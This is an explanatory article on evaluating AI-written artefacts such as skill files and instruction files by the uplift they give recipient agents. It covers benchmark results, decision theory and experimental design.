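# Measuring a model's output by how much it helps another model

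## What the score measures and why it depends on the recipient

One way to evaluate a text written by an AI system is to give it to a second AI system and measure how much it improves that system's work. Explanations, critiques, documents, stored memories and sets of instructions can all serve as *artefacts*, meaning outputs of one agent that another agent can use. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in steps, with tools such as a file system or a web browser. The *producer* is the agent that makes the artefact. The experimenter gives the artefact to another agent, the *recipient*, and measures the recipient's performance.

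Suppose a producer writes a one-page checklist for repairing faulty spreadsheets, and two agents attempt a set of repair tasks with and without it, over enough runs to rule out chance. The weak agent solves 30% of the tasks without the checklist and 55% with it, a gain of 25 points. The strong agent solves 80% without it and 78% with it, a loss of 2 points, perhaps because it now works through steps that it used to skip for good reason. A judge who reads the checklist and marks it out of ten gives it a single mark, which can't be accurate for both agents.

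### Uplift

The name for this gain or loss is *uplift*:

U(a; R, T) = E[score of R on T with a] − E[score of R on T without a]

E is the expected value, the average over tasks drawn from T and over repeated runs, since a model's output varies between runs. The letter a specifies the exact artefact, including its wording and any scripts that come with it. T specifies the task distribution, here a certain kind of spreadsheet repair. A checklist that helps with broken formulas may do nothing for mismatched dates. R specifies the recipient, which includes both the model and its *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, files and artefacts and runs its actions. If the harness puts the checklist in a folder that the model never opens, the uplift is zero however good the checklist is.

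Researchers have applied this definition most directly to *skill files*, which are reusable written procedures, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load while working on a class of tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), each agent attempts every task three times per condition. A *verifier*, a program that inspects the final result, marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The *pass rate* is the share of successes, averaged within each task and then across tasks so that every task counts equally. Utility is the pass rate with the skill file minus the pass rate without it, for a fixed model, harness and set of tasks.

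The score depends a good deal on that last condition. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison for 18 such pairings and found average gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Saying that a skill file is worth 15 points is therefore incomplete without naming the recipient, much as saying that a drug lowers blood pressure by 15 points is incomplete without naming the patients.

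Differences between recipients do not always affect which artefact to choose, however. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026), a theoretical treatment of messages between language models, argues that the risk of misreading can vary widely between receivers while one message remains the best choice for all of them. In that case, knowing the receiver does not improve the decision. The same holds for uplift. If the checklist had raised the strong agent's score by 3 points instead of lowering it by 2, the sensible policy would be to give it to both agents. The person choosing has to know the recipient when a checklist helps one agent and hurts another, or when two checklists rank differently for different agents.

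### Judges and reference texts

Measuring uplift takes many runs. It takes less compute to have a language model read the artefact and rate it. Under the rubric in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), for example, the judge model scores a skill file from 0 to 10 on several criteria, one of which is whether the instructions are specific, ordered and "executable by an agent reading them cold". Under the judge prompt in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), the model rates from 1 to 5 how fully a set of skills covers a task, and the top mark means "an agent with these skills has everything it needs". Neither rubric specifies which agent. In the notation above, the rating depends on a, and sometimes on T, but not on R.

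The rating, on the other hand, does depend on the judge. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* rotated three judge models over 145 skill files and found that the absolute scores varied with the judge. The literature review in *SkillEval* (2026) cites findings that the order of two candidates can change which one a judge prefers, that irrelevant information can sway a judge, and that judges of code can change their scores after surface edits that don't change what the program does. It also reports that strong judges can agree well with people about the quality of dialogue and prose. But agreeing with a human reader about quality is a different task from predicting what a recipient will do with the text.

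*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) tested that second job directly. GPT-5.4 predicted which of two skill texts would give better downstream performance. Over 151 pairs whose measured uplifts differed by more than 0.5%, it was right 46.4% of the time, which is about chance. Where the uplifts differed by 5% or more, it was right only 15.8% of the time. Reversing its picks would have been right about five times in six on those pairs, but this is one judge on a subset of the 151 pairs, and it would be rash to expect the same result elsewhere. The safer conclusion is that the text a judge prefers can be the one that helps less.

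Web search researchers faced a version of this problem earlier, because a document can be relevant to a query without being useful to the person searching. In *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation*, Dewan, Liu and colleagues (2025) prompted five language models to label documents for usefulness, giving them records of what users clicked, how long they stayed and how satisfied they were. The best rank correlation with human usefulness labels was 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is a moderate correlation, even though the models had far more evidence about the reader than a rubric for skill files provides.

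One could tell the judge which model will read the artefact and ask for a separate rating for each recipient. The rating would then be a forecast of uplift, and checking its accuracy requires running the recipient.

Similarity to a reference text also leaves out the recipient. The experimenter compares the artefact with one that an expert wrote, by counting shared words or by having a model compare meanings. If the checklist differs from the expert's version by one wrong character in a command, it is almost identical to the reference, but every run that relies on the command fails. Putting the expert's checklist in quite different words lowers the count of shared words but may not change the recipient's pass rate.

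### How an artefact reaches the recipient

In the cases so far, the recipient reads the artefact while doing the task. The recipient is then normally *frozen*, meaning its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change, so the effect disappears when the artefact is removed.

An experimenter can instead use the artefact as training data. Training changes the recipient's weights, and the recipient is then tested without the artefact in its context. "With a" now means "after training on a", and the fair comparison is with a copy of the model that went through the same training on something else. The specification of R must now include the amount and method of training. An artefact that helps little when read during a task might work well as training data, or the reverse.

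A recipient can also use an artefact to predict another model's behaviour. The recipient reads an explanation of how a model makes its decisions, then guesses that model's answers to new inputs, as in student simulation tests. The score is the share of correct guesses. An explanation can score highly without helping the recipient do the underlying task. For example, a recipient that learns that a model always picks the longest option in a multiple-choice test can predict the model's answers without knowing the correct ones.

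The uplift formula covers all these uses, but ten-point gains in different uses are not comparable. Uplift can also serve a separate purpose, which is training the *producer*. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn more. If the reward is the recipient's uplift, the producer is trained to raise the same score that measures its output.

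### Value of information

Decision theorists had a quantity of this form long before language models existed. *Reflections on information and information value* (Sheridan, 1995) contrasts information in Claude Shannon's theory, which is the reduction in uncertainty that a message brings about, with the *value* of information, which R. A. Howard set out in 1966. The value is how much more one can gain by acting with the information than without it. A message can remove a great deal of uncertainty and still have no value if the recipient would have done the same thing without it.

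*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, gives an example in which a bettor can get a free tip before deciding whether to bet $1 on a horse, for a profit of $1 if it wins. Suppose the tipster forecasts a win half the time, and the bettor believes that the horse wins 70% of the time after a favourable forecast and 30% after an unfavourable one. Without the tip, the horse has an even chance, so betting and not betting are both worth zero. With the tip, the bettor bets only after a favourable forecast and expects to gain 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $0.20, so the tip is worth 20 cents. It would be worth nothing to someone who already knows the result or whom no bookmaker will serve. The value of the same tip therefore depends on what the recipient already knows and what it can do.

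Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied a strict standard for ranking signals, which he called experiments, in a way that holds for every decision-maker. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, whatever actions are available, every pattern of expected losses that a decision-maker can attain with B is also attainable with A. He connected this with a simpler-looking standard, that B's results can be produced by adding random noise to A's results, without observing the world again. He proved that meeting this second standard makes A more informative, but proved the converse only for cases with two possible states of the world. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with showing that the two standards are equivalent for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof and removed that restriction.

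The resulting order leaves many pairs unranked. A checklist with some lines deleted at random is a noisy copy of the original, so no ideal decision-maker would do better with it. But if one checklist covers date formats and another covers broken formulas, neither is a noisy copy of the other, and each is more useful for some decision problems. Even for ideal recipients, then, there is no universal ranking of artefacts, and any ranking has to specify the task.

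Blackwell compared signals across all decision problems. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) examines when one decision-maker values information more than another, which is closer to the question about recipients. Each agent has a function that gives its best expected payoff for any beliefs it might hold. Agent 1 values information more than agent 2 if agent 1's function minus agent 2's is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so spreading beliefs out towards certainty raises the average difference. An agent can have the higher payoff at every belief and still have less to gain from information, as the strong agent does with the checklist.

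### Why free information can hurt a language model

Having little left to learn explains a gain near zero, but nothing so far explains why the strong agent lost 2 points. For an ideal decision-maker, free information cannot have a negative expected value. I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

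Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the argument in a few lines. Someone who decides now must choose one act to cover every result that an observation might have had. Someone who looks first can choose the best act for each result separately. Write P(e) for the probability of result e, and EU(A | e) for the expected utility of act A given that result:

Σ over e of [max over A of P(e) × EU(A | e)] ≥ max over A of [Σ over e of P(e) × EU(A | e)]

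The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of deciding now. They differ only in the order of adding and maximising. The left side can never be smaller, because someone who looks first can still choose the same act whatever the result. It is larger whenever some possible result would change the decision.

Skyrms states that the proof assumes the observation does not itself reduce utility or alter the situation or the available acts. It also assumes that the decision-maker updates by *conditionalization* (the new probability of each hypothesis is its old probability given the evidence), then picks the act with the highest expected utility, and is certain in advance of doing both. His counterexamples are a prisoner whose captor is about to make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the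 worst act. Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for an agent who conditionalizes, if the observation is too inexact for the agent to know exactly what evidence it has received.

A reminder can count as information under the theorem, so the theorem can apply to a checklist even though a capable model could often have worked out every item for itself. Skyrms shows that the result holds even when the "observation" is only further thought, provided that the agent's present probabilities equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have afterwards.

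The theorem concerns the payoff that the decision-maker expects given its own beliefs, whereas uplift is what the experimenter measures. Ahmed and Salow point out that an actual tip may mislead. Suppose that the horse wins only 40% of the time after a favourable forecast, but the bettor believes it wins 70% of the time. The bettor reasons correctly in following the tip, yet loses 10 cents per race on average. Similarly, a perfectly rational recipient could show negative uplift if it trusted a bad checklist too much.

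Language models also break the assumptions. Reading is not free for them, because the artefact takes up space in a limited context (the text a model can take in at once) and following it uses up steps. They also don't reliably conditionalize. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models across several scenarios and found that they generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs on material in their context. In *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model that began with a strong belief in a hypothesis received 25 statements supporting it and 25 contradicting it. Such balanced evidence should have left the belief largely intact, and a formal Bayesian calculation put it at 0.74. The model's own answer fell to 0.51, as though it had started with no opinion. A strong agent that disregards its prior beliefs in this way when given a mediocre checklist will discard a better method of its own.

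The order of evidence also matters, though it should not for a Bayesian. In the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models sharply lowered their probability of conviction when weak evidence followed strong evidence, and telling them to update as Bayesians did not fix this. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updating was roughly Bayesian early in a game but deteriorated over long interactions, which is a concern for agents with tasks that take many steps.

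*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update more coherently, so departures from Bayesian updating may shrink. The persuasion study also found moderate correlations between large models' beliefs and the correct Bayesian ones. But the theorem that rules out every loss still does not apply to models that only tend to be roughly right.

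A model can have good beliefs and still act on them poorly. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) separates the two steps in a simulated coding job with 46 states. One model estimated the probabilities of each move's outcomes, and an exact solver turned those estimates into a plan that took 29.94 minutes per task, the same as a plan built from the true probabilities. When the model chose the moves directly, tasks took 32.96 minutes. With an earlier model that reasoned before each choice, they took 32.21. The estimates were good enough, and the time was lost in choosing the moves. However, Claude wrote the simulated world, including its probabilities, and the problem came with a sufficient list of states, which is more help than an agent usually gets.

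## Running the comparison with and without the artefact

The uplift formula subtracts the recipient's average score without the artefact from its average score with it. An experimenter can estimate both averages by having the same recipient attempt the same tasks under each condition, which statisticians call a paired comparison. A hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty cancels out of the difference.

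### The procedure

Evaluators should first choose the tasks and the verifier, before anyone knows how the artefact performs. For the spreadsheet checklist, each task would consist of a faulty file, an instruction and a program that inspects the repaired file. Each task should also have a reference solution that passes the verifier. Otherwise, when the agent fails a task both with and without the checklist, the cause might be a broken verifier. Whoever writes the checklist should not have seen the tasks, to avoid *leakage*, where an artefact raises the score by containing the answer to a test item.

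Next, the experimenter fixes the recipient, recording the model and harness versions, the reasoning effort, the time limit and whether the agent can reach the internet. If any of these changes between the two conditions, the difference in scores no longer measures only the artefact's effect.

The agent then attempts each task in both conditions, starting every time from a fresh copy of the same environment. Experimenters usually do this with a container, a sealed set of software and files built from a fixed recipe and deleted after the run. In a reused container, files left over from one attempt could help the next. Code repositories also change from week to week. SWE-Skills-Bench, a test of 49 public skill files, therefore keeps each repository at one saved version, according to the survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026). The artefact must also reach the agent by only one route.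 *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compares several ways of giving an agent a project's documentation. The experimenters deleted the project's own instruction file in every condition so that the agent couldn't find the material there.

One attempt per condition is weak evidence about a single task, so the experimenter repeats each attempt and averages within the task. Suppose an agent makes three attempts per condition at three repair tasks. With the checklist, its successes go from one to three on the first task, from none to one on the second, and from three to two on the third. The differences in success rate are +67, +33 and −33 percentage points, with a mean of +22. The individual differences are worth keeping alongside the mean because they show that the checklist may be hurting performance on the third task.

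The experimenter needs to decide in advance how to handle runs that end without a result. It makes sense to rerun an attempt if the computer running the test crashes. A timeout should count as a failure, because the artefact can cause one by leading the agent to take a longer approach.

The last step is to log whether the agent opened the artefact. If a checklist gives no uplift, the remedy depends on whether the agent followed it or never read it.

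### SkillsBench

Li and colleagues followed most of this procedure on a large scale in the latest version of SkillsBench. It has 87 tasks in 8 domains, and a human specialist would need at least an hour for 81 of them. The agent received the same instruction and container in both conditions, except that in one the container also included a folder of skill files. They ran each of the 18 pairings of model and harness, or *configurations*, three times per task in each condition, for a total of 9,396 runs. They treated timeouts more leniently than the rule above, counting a timed-out run as a failure only when they had no finished run to use in its place. This favours whichever condition times out more often.

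The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skill files to 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 points. Every configuration improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 points for GLM 5.1, both in an open-source harness called OpenHands. The pass rate includes some partial credit for runs that passed only some of a task's checks, but the share of runs that solved the task completely rose by a similar 16.4 points, from 31.3% to 47.7%.

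A gain this large could mean that the skill files contain the answers, so Li and colleagues took several precautions. Contributors had to draw the skill files from public repositories or from their own earlier work, independently of the benchmark. An automated check rejected any file that contained the task's filenames, constants or expected outputs, or commands copied from the reference solution. The task instructions never name a skill file, so the agent has to find the right one. A maintainer then spent at least half an hour reviewing each task.

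These checks catch copied answers, but some useful content is harder to classify. Li and colleagues read the logs of the ten tasks with the largest gains. In one, the agent had to identify rivers at risk of flooding, and the skill file named the probability distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequencies. This is hydrological expertise, and the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. In other tasks, the useful content was the exact file format that the verifier inspects, or a property of the result that it tests for. Such details might help with every task of that kind or only with this verifier, and searching for copied constants doesn't distinguish the two cases. A stricter test would use the same skill file on a second task of the same kind, with a verifier that someone else wrote.

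The 16.6-point gain also depends on how the tasks and skill files were chosen. Reviewers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the two conditions, and contributors had to confirm that their task was significantly easier with the skill files. The files came from the best quarter of those available, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on the benchmark's quality rubric, against 6.2 for public skill files in general. The result therefore estimates what good skill files do on tasks that suit them, and Li and colleagues call it an optimistic scenario. They also acknowledge that some of the gain could come from the extra text rather than its content. They could test this with a *sham artefact*, a file of the same form without the useful content.

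The gains varied widely by domain. Natural science gained 28.8 points, media production 24.1, cybersecurity 18.9, industrial systems 15.7, finance 14.2, office work 12.6, software engineering 11.6, and mathematics and operations research 9.7. Li and colleagues suggest that skill files help most where models saw few worked procedures in training. Room for improvement cannot explain these differences, since natural science and mathematics started from similar pass rates, 42.0% and 45.7%. But each domain has only 5 to 16 tasks, and one of the five media tasks, which gained 59.3 points, accounts for about half of the media average.

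On 13 of the 87 tasks, the average score was lower with the skill files, by at most 7.4 points. Each task has 54 runs per condition (18 configurations with three trials each), so a loss of 7.4 points amounts to four runs, which could easily be chance. In the logs, Li and colleagues found skill files that prescribed a heavier method than the task needed, led the agent away from a better approach of its own, or directed it to a solver it could not debug. An artefact could plausibly do harm in these ways, but the losses are too small to establish that this happened on any particular task. The large gains are much less likely to be chance. On the task with the biggest gain, 1 of 54 runs succeeded without the skill files and 51 of 54 succeeded with them.

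### The same model in two harnesses

Li and colleagues ran three of the models both in OpenHands and in a harness from each model's developer. Pass rates and gains are in percentage points, and the last column gives the share of runs in which the agent opened one of the task's skill files.

| Model | Harness | Without | With | Gain | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | +19.7 | 99.2% |
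| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | +15.8 | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 | +24.8 | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8 | 52.8 | +19.0 | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | +18.2 | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1 | 53.1 | +11.1 | 74.3% |

All three models gained more in their developer's harness, probably for different reasons. GPT-5.5 ended at nearly the same pass rate in both harnesses but gained more in Codex because it started lower there. Gemini opened the skill files far more often in its own harness, which may account for much of its extra gain. Claude gained 7 points more in Claude Code than in OpenHands despite opening the files slightly less often, so the harness must also affect what happens after the agent finds the file.

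Looking only at the runs in which the agent opened a skill file can overstate the file's value, because the agent chose when to open it and may have done so mainly on tasks where it was already more likely to succeed. In OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill file in 141 of 261 runs and scored 68.7% in those. Its overall score implies that it scored about 34% in the other 120, almost exactly its 33.8% without skill files. The 35-point difference may therefore partly reflect which tasks it opened files on. The 19.0-point gain over all runs avoids this problem because it includes the runs in which the agent opened no file. For the same reason, medical trials count patients who never took the drug they were assigned.

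### Normalised gain

An agent that solves 90% of its tasks can gain at most 10 percentage points, while one that solves 10% can gain up to 90. Li and colleagues therefore also report *normalised gain*, which divides uplift by the largest uplift possible. They took the measure from Richard Hake's 1998 survey of physics courses.

Write p₀ for the pass rate without the artefact and p₁ for the pass rate with it. The agent fails a share 1 − p₀ of its attempts without help. Suppose that the artefact turns a fraction g of those failures into successes and spoils none of the existing successes. Then

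p₁ = p₀ + g(1 − p₀)

and solving for g gives

g = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Skill files raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score in Gemini CLI from 36.0% to 60.8%. Its normalised gain, the share of the gap to a perfect score that was closed, is 38.7% (24.8/64.0). Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands went from 45.7% to 54.1%, a normalised gain of 15.5% (8.4/54.3). Claude's higher starting point explains little of the difference, since it still had 54 points to gain.

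The choice between raw and normalised gain can also change which model comes out ahead. In OpenHands, MiniMax M2.7 gained 16.8 points and GPT-5.5 gained 15.8. But GPT-5.5 had much less room to improve, so its normalised gain was higher, at 32.6% compared with 20.5% for MiniMax M2.7.

If the artefact repairs a fraction r of the failures but also spoils a fraction s of the successes, the normalised gain g is the net effect, r − s·p₀/(1 − p₀). The factor p₀/(1 − p₀) grows quickly as p₀ approaches 1, so the same s lowers g much more for a strong agent than for a weak one. In the checklist example, the weak agent's rise from 30% to 55% is a normalised gain of 36%, and the strong agent's fall from 80% to 78% is a normalised gain of −10%.

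Li and colleagues warned in the first version of the benchmark that the normalised difference is 50% both for a rise from 90% to 95% and for a rise from 10% to 55%. The rise from 90% is only a few extra successes, and so close to the ceiling, a small error in either pass rate would change the normalised figure a lot. The plain differences are 5 and 45 percentage points, so reporting the plain difference alongside the normalised one avoids confusing the two cases.

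There are two ways to average normalised gains, and they give different answers. The latest version reports a mean of 25.5%, which is the average of 18 separate normalised gains. Computing a single gain from the mean pass rates gives 16.6/66.1, or about 25.1%. Each configuration's uplift equals its normalised gain multiplied by its room for improvement. Adding up the uplifts and dividing by the total room therefore gives a weighted average:

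gain of the means = Σ gᵢ(1 − p₀ᵢ) / Σ (1 − p₀ᵢ)

Configurations with low starting scores have more room to improve, so they count for more in the gain of the means. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, for example, has 84 points of room and a normalised gain of only 4.9%. If it and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI were the only two configurations, the mean of the gains would be 21.8% and the gain of the means 19.5%. The difference is small across all 18 configurations, but a paper should still specify which average it uses.

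### When agents write their own skill files

If agents could write their own skill files as well as experts do, nobody would need to curate them. Li and colleagues tested whether agents can do this in both versions of SkillsBench, and the two versions gave rather different results.

In the first version, the agent had to write down relevant procedures before solving the task, all within one run. Over five configurations, the average pass rate was 1.3 points lower than without skill files, with individual results ranging from −5.6 points for GPT-5.2 to +1.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison has to be paired, with the same configurations in both conditions. The five configurations averaged 22.3% without skill files and 21.0% with self-written ones. Two other configurations ran without skill files but never ran the self-written condition, and including them raises the average without skill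 files to 24.3%, which would make the loss appear to be 3.3 points.

The latest version splits the work into two sessions. In the first, an agent receives the task and Anthropic's skill file on writing skill files, and is told to write skill files but not solve the task. In the second, a new agent attempts the task with only those files. Pass rates were lower than without any skill files, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. Expert skill files had raised pass rates for the same three configurations by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

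The models, the method and the tasks all changed between the versions, so the results are not evidence that newer models write worse skill files. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which also used the 87-task release, counted 79 tasks in common with an earlier snapshot of 86. Some of those 79 had new instructions, skill files or environments.

The self-written condition also had flaws. Claude ran at a higher effort setting than in its baseline. In Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent wrote its files once per task and all three trials used them, so one bad file could spoil all three. A few runs are also missing, but too few to change the overall result. Even if every missing run had been a success scored as a failure, that would account for about 1 point in two configurations and 3 in Gemini's.

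To find out what went wrong, Li and colleagues read the logs of a dozen runs, mostly from tasks with extreme differences between conditions. They blamed three things:

- **Unopened files.** In Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of the 12 runs that they checked never listed, read or mentioned the self-written files.
- **Lost working time.** In Claude Code, the writing and solving stages shared one trial. On a task about converting a 3D model, the agent produced a correct file while preparing its notes, obeyed the order not to submit it, and was still writing the notes when the run ended.
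- **Confident mistakes.** On a task about measuring a 3D scan, the agent's own skill file insisted that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script without question and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The expert's file warned against exactly this assumption. The case is less clear than it looks, though, because a later change to the verifier made it accept the millimetre reading as well.

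Unopened files should leave the score about where it was, so they cannot explain an 11-point loss. For Codex and Gemini CLI, writing also took no time from solving, so most of the deficit remains unexplained. Perhaps the audited runs were unusual, or something else differed between the conditions. In *SoK*, a survey of skill files, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier −1.3 to incorrect or overly specific advice. The audit found bad advice, but it does not show that this caused most of the loss.

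The clearest success in the audit was a case of leakage. Claude Code wrote its skill file for a web-page repair inside the environment where it would later solve the task. The file named the faulty components and listed every page element that the verifier checks. Runs with this file passed every time, while runs with the expert's general guidance failed every time.

Self-written procedures look better in a simpler setting. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) compared expert-written and model-written skill files on 382 workplace tasks, and the model-written files often did better. On data science tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 42% with no file, 47% with the expert-written file and 55% with the model-written one. The files went straight into the prompt, so the recipient could not overlook them, and each covered a general skill such as handling spreadsheets.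 The average gain was only 2.8 points, and even that overstates the benefit because it uses whichever of the two files did better for each model.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Developers place an AGENTS.md file in a code repository to tell coding agents how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help agents fix bugs and add features. Unlike the SkillsBench reviewers, they did not select for tasks that the artefact makes easier.

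Four agents attempted two sets of Python tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from popular repositories, none of which contains an instruction file from its developers. CTXBENCH, collected for this study, has 138 tasks from 12 less familiar repositories, all of which contain one. Each agent attempted every task once without an instruction file and once with a file that a model had generated using the agent's recommended settings. On CTXBENCH, each agent also attempted every task with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed all the tests for that task. The success rates on CTXBENCH were as follows, each with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

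| Model and harness | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini, Codex | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder, Qwen Code | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

Generated files lowered the success rate by about 2 points on average here and by half a point on SWE-bench Lite. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes is statistically significant. If developers' files had no effect, a difference at least as large as theirs would still occur about 21% of the time. With a single attempt per task, the study can rule out a gain on the scale of SkillsBench but not a modest one. Developers' files outperformed generated ones by about 4 points, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance only 3.8% of the time.

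The files changed how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Most generated files included an overview of the repository, but these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the generated files repeated what agents could already read elsewhere in the repository. To check, they deleted the rest of the documentation and ran three of the agents again. The generated files now raised the success rate by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. The uplift therefore depended on what else the agents could read. A generated summary will probably add little to a project that is already well documented.

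The success rate also leaves out part of what these files are for. A developer may write one to enforce a naming convention or a security rule, and an agent that follows it will not pass more tests. To measure that benefit, the verifier would have to check whether the agent followed the convention or rule.

### Cost as a second outcome

The instruction files barely changed success rates, but they made the agents take more steps and cost more to run. Generated files raised the cost of running the models by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and added 2.5 and 3.9 steps per task, respectively. Developers' files added 3.3 steps per task and raised the cost by up to 19%. These increases are statistically significant, and the extra testing and reading explains them. An evaluation that measured only success rates would have missed them.

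Skill files had no such consistent effect in SkillsBench. With them, Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands cost $6.37 per run instead of $10.99 and finished in 6.5 minutes instead of 10, while solving more tasks. In Claude Code, the same model's cost rose from $5.21 to $6.74. A good procedure can save an agent from searching for one, but it can also add work the agent would have skipped.

Tokens, the pieces of text by which providers usually charge, are an imperfect measure of cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 57% more tokens per run with skill files, but its average cost fell from $12.34 to $10.15, probably in part because providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. Time and number of steps can also change differently from tokens and cost, so it is safest to log all four.

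When an artefact raises both success and cost, dividing the extra cost per run by the increase in success rate gives the cost of each additional success. Skill files raised the cost per run of Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands from $0.84 to $1.88 and its pass rate by 19.0 points, so each additional success cost about $5.50 (1.04/0.19). For GPT-5.2 on CTXBENCH, the developers' instruction files added $0.16 per run and 2.9 points, which also gives about $5.50. However, the 2.9-point gain could be due to chance, and if the true gain is zero, the extra spending produces no additional successes.

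These figures exclude the cost of producing the artefact, which matters more the less often the artefact is used. If a checklist costs $20 to write and saves 50 cents per repair, it pays for itself after 40 repairs. The self-written skill files in SkillsBench were used in at most three runs each, so even a good one was unlikely to recover the cost of the session spent writing it.

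## Choosing the comparison condition and the number of runs

Most of the results so far compare an agent that has an artefact with the same agent without one. Other comparisons are possible, and each measures something different. Suppose that the weak agent from the spreadsheet example, which solves 55% of repair tasks with the checklist, also attempts them under five other conditions:

| Comparison condition | Pass rate | Uplift of the checklist | What the uplift measures |
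|---|---|---|---|
| No artefact | 30% | +25 | The effect of adding the checklist to the agent as it stands |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | 28% | +27 | The effect of the content, apart from the longer prompt |
| Sham checklist | 33% | +22 | The effect of the useful steps, apart from having a repair checklist at all |
| Best existing checklist | 51% | +4 | The improvement over what users already have |
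| No artefact, same extra compute | 42% | +13 | The advantage over spending the same resources on more work by the agent |

The checklist is worth writing if the alternative is nothing. If a good one already exists, it may not be.

### One run shows one outcome

Statisticians describe such comparisons in terms of *potential outcomes*. Each run has a score it would get with the artefact, Y₁, and a score it would get without it, Y₀. The artefact's effect on that run is Y₁ − Y₀, but an experimenter can observe only one of the two scores. If the agent repairs a file when given the checklist, nobody can observe whether the same run would have failed without it, because the model makes different random choices in a second run.

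The averages are easier to measure because the experimenter can start as many fresh runs of each task as the budget allows, both with and without the artefact. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of how researchers evaluate tools and skill files, Zhang (2026) writes μ₁(x) for the average score on task x over many runs with the artefact, and μ₀(x) for the average without it. Uplift is the mean of μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) over the tasks.

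If an agent keeps a memory between runs, one run can affect the next even when each starts in a fresh copy of the environment. For its headline results, *SkillBuffBench* (2026) therefore also starts each run with a new session and an empty memory.

Zhang shows that counting the tasks an artefact harms, meaning those that the agent solved without it and failed with it, can mistake chance differences between runs for harm. If an artefact does nothing and the agent solves each task half the time in either condition, the true share of harmed tasks is zero. Yet with one independent run per condition, a quarter of the tasks will show a success without the artefact and a failure with it. With three runs per condition, the agent will have fewer successes with the artefact on 34% of the tasks, and adding more tasks will only bring the estimate closer to 34%.

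Zhang's remedy is to compute a confidence interval for each task's difference, with the intervals wide enough to hold for all the tasks at once. The evaluator then reports the share of tasks whose whole interval lies below zero, which count as confidently harmed by the artefact, and the share whose interval extends below zero, which count as possibly harmed. None of the studies in Zhang's review reported either share.

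### No artefact, or irrelevant text of equal length

Comparing against no artefact suits a decision about whether to deploy one. The difference in score includes the effects of everything that comes with the artefact, such as a longer prompt and extra steps. Zhang points out that the user is deploying these too, so there is no need to correct for them. But this comparison doesn't show why the score changed, or why it didn't.

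If advice barely changes a model's score compared with no advice, the advice could have been useless, or it could have been good but the longer prompt distracted the model. Huang (2026) separated these possibilities in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four skill files, for data cleaning, database queries, statistics and reporting. Nine model configurations then attempted 56 tasks, answering each in a single reply. The skill files increased the average prompt from 287 to 1,293 tokens. Huang used guides to setting up office supplies as the control, with the same layout as the skill files and within 1% of their length.

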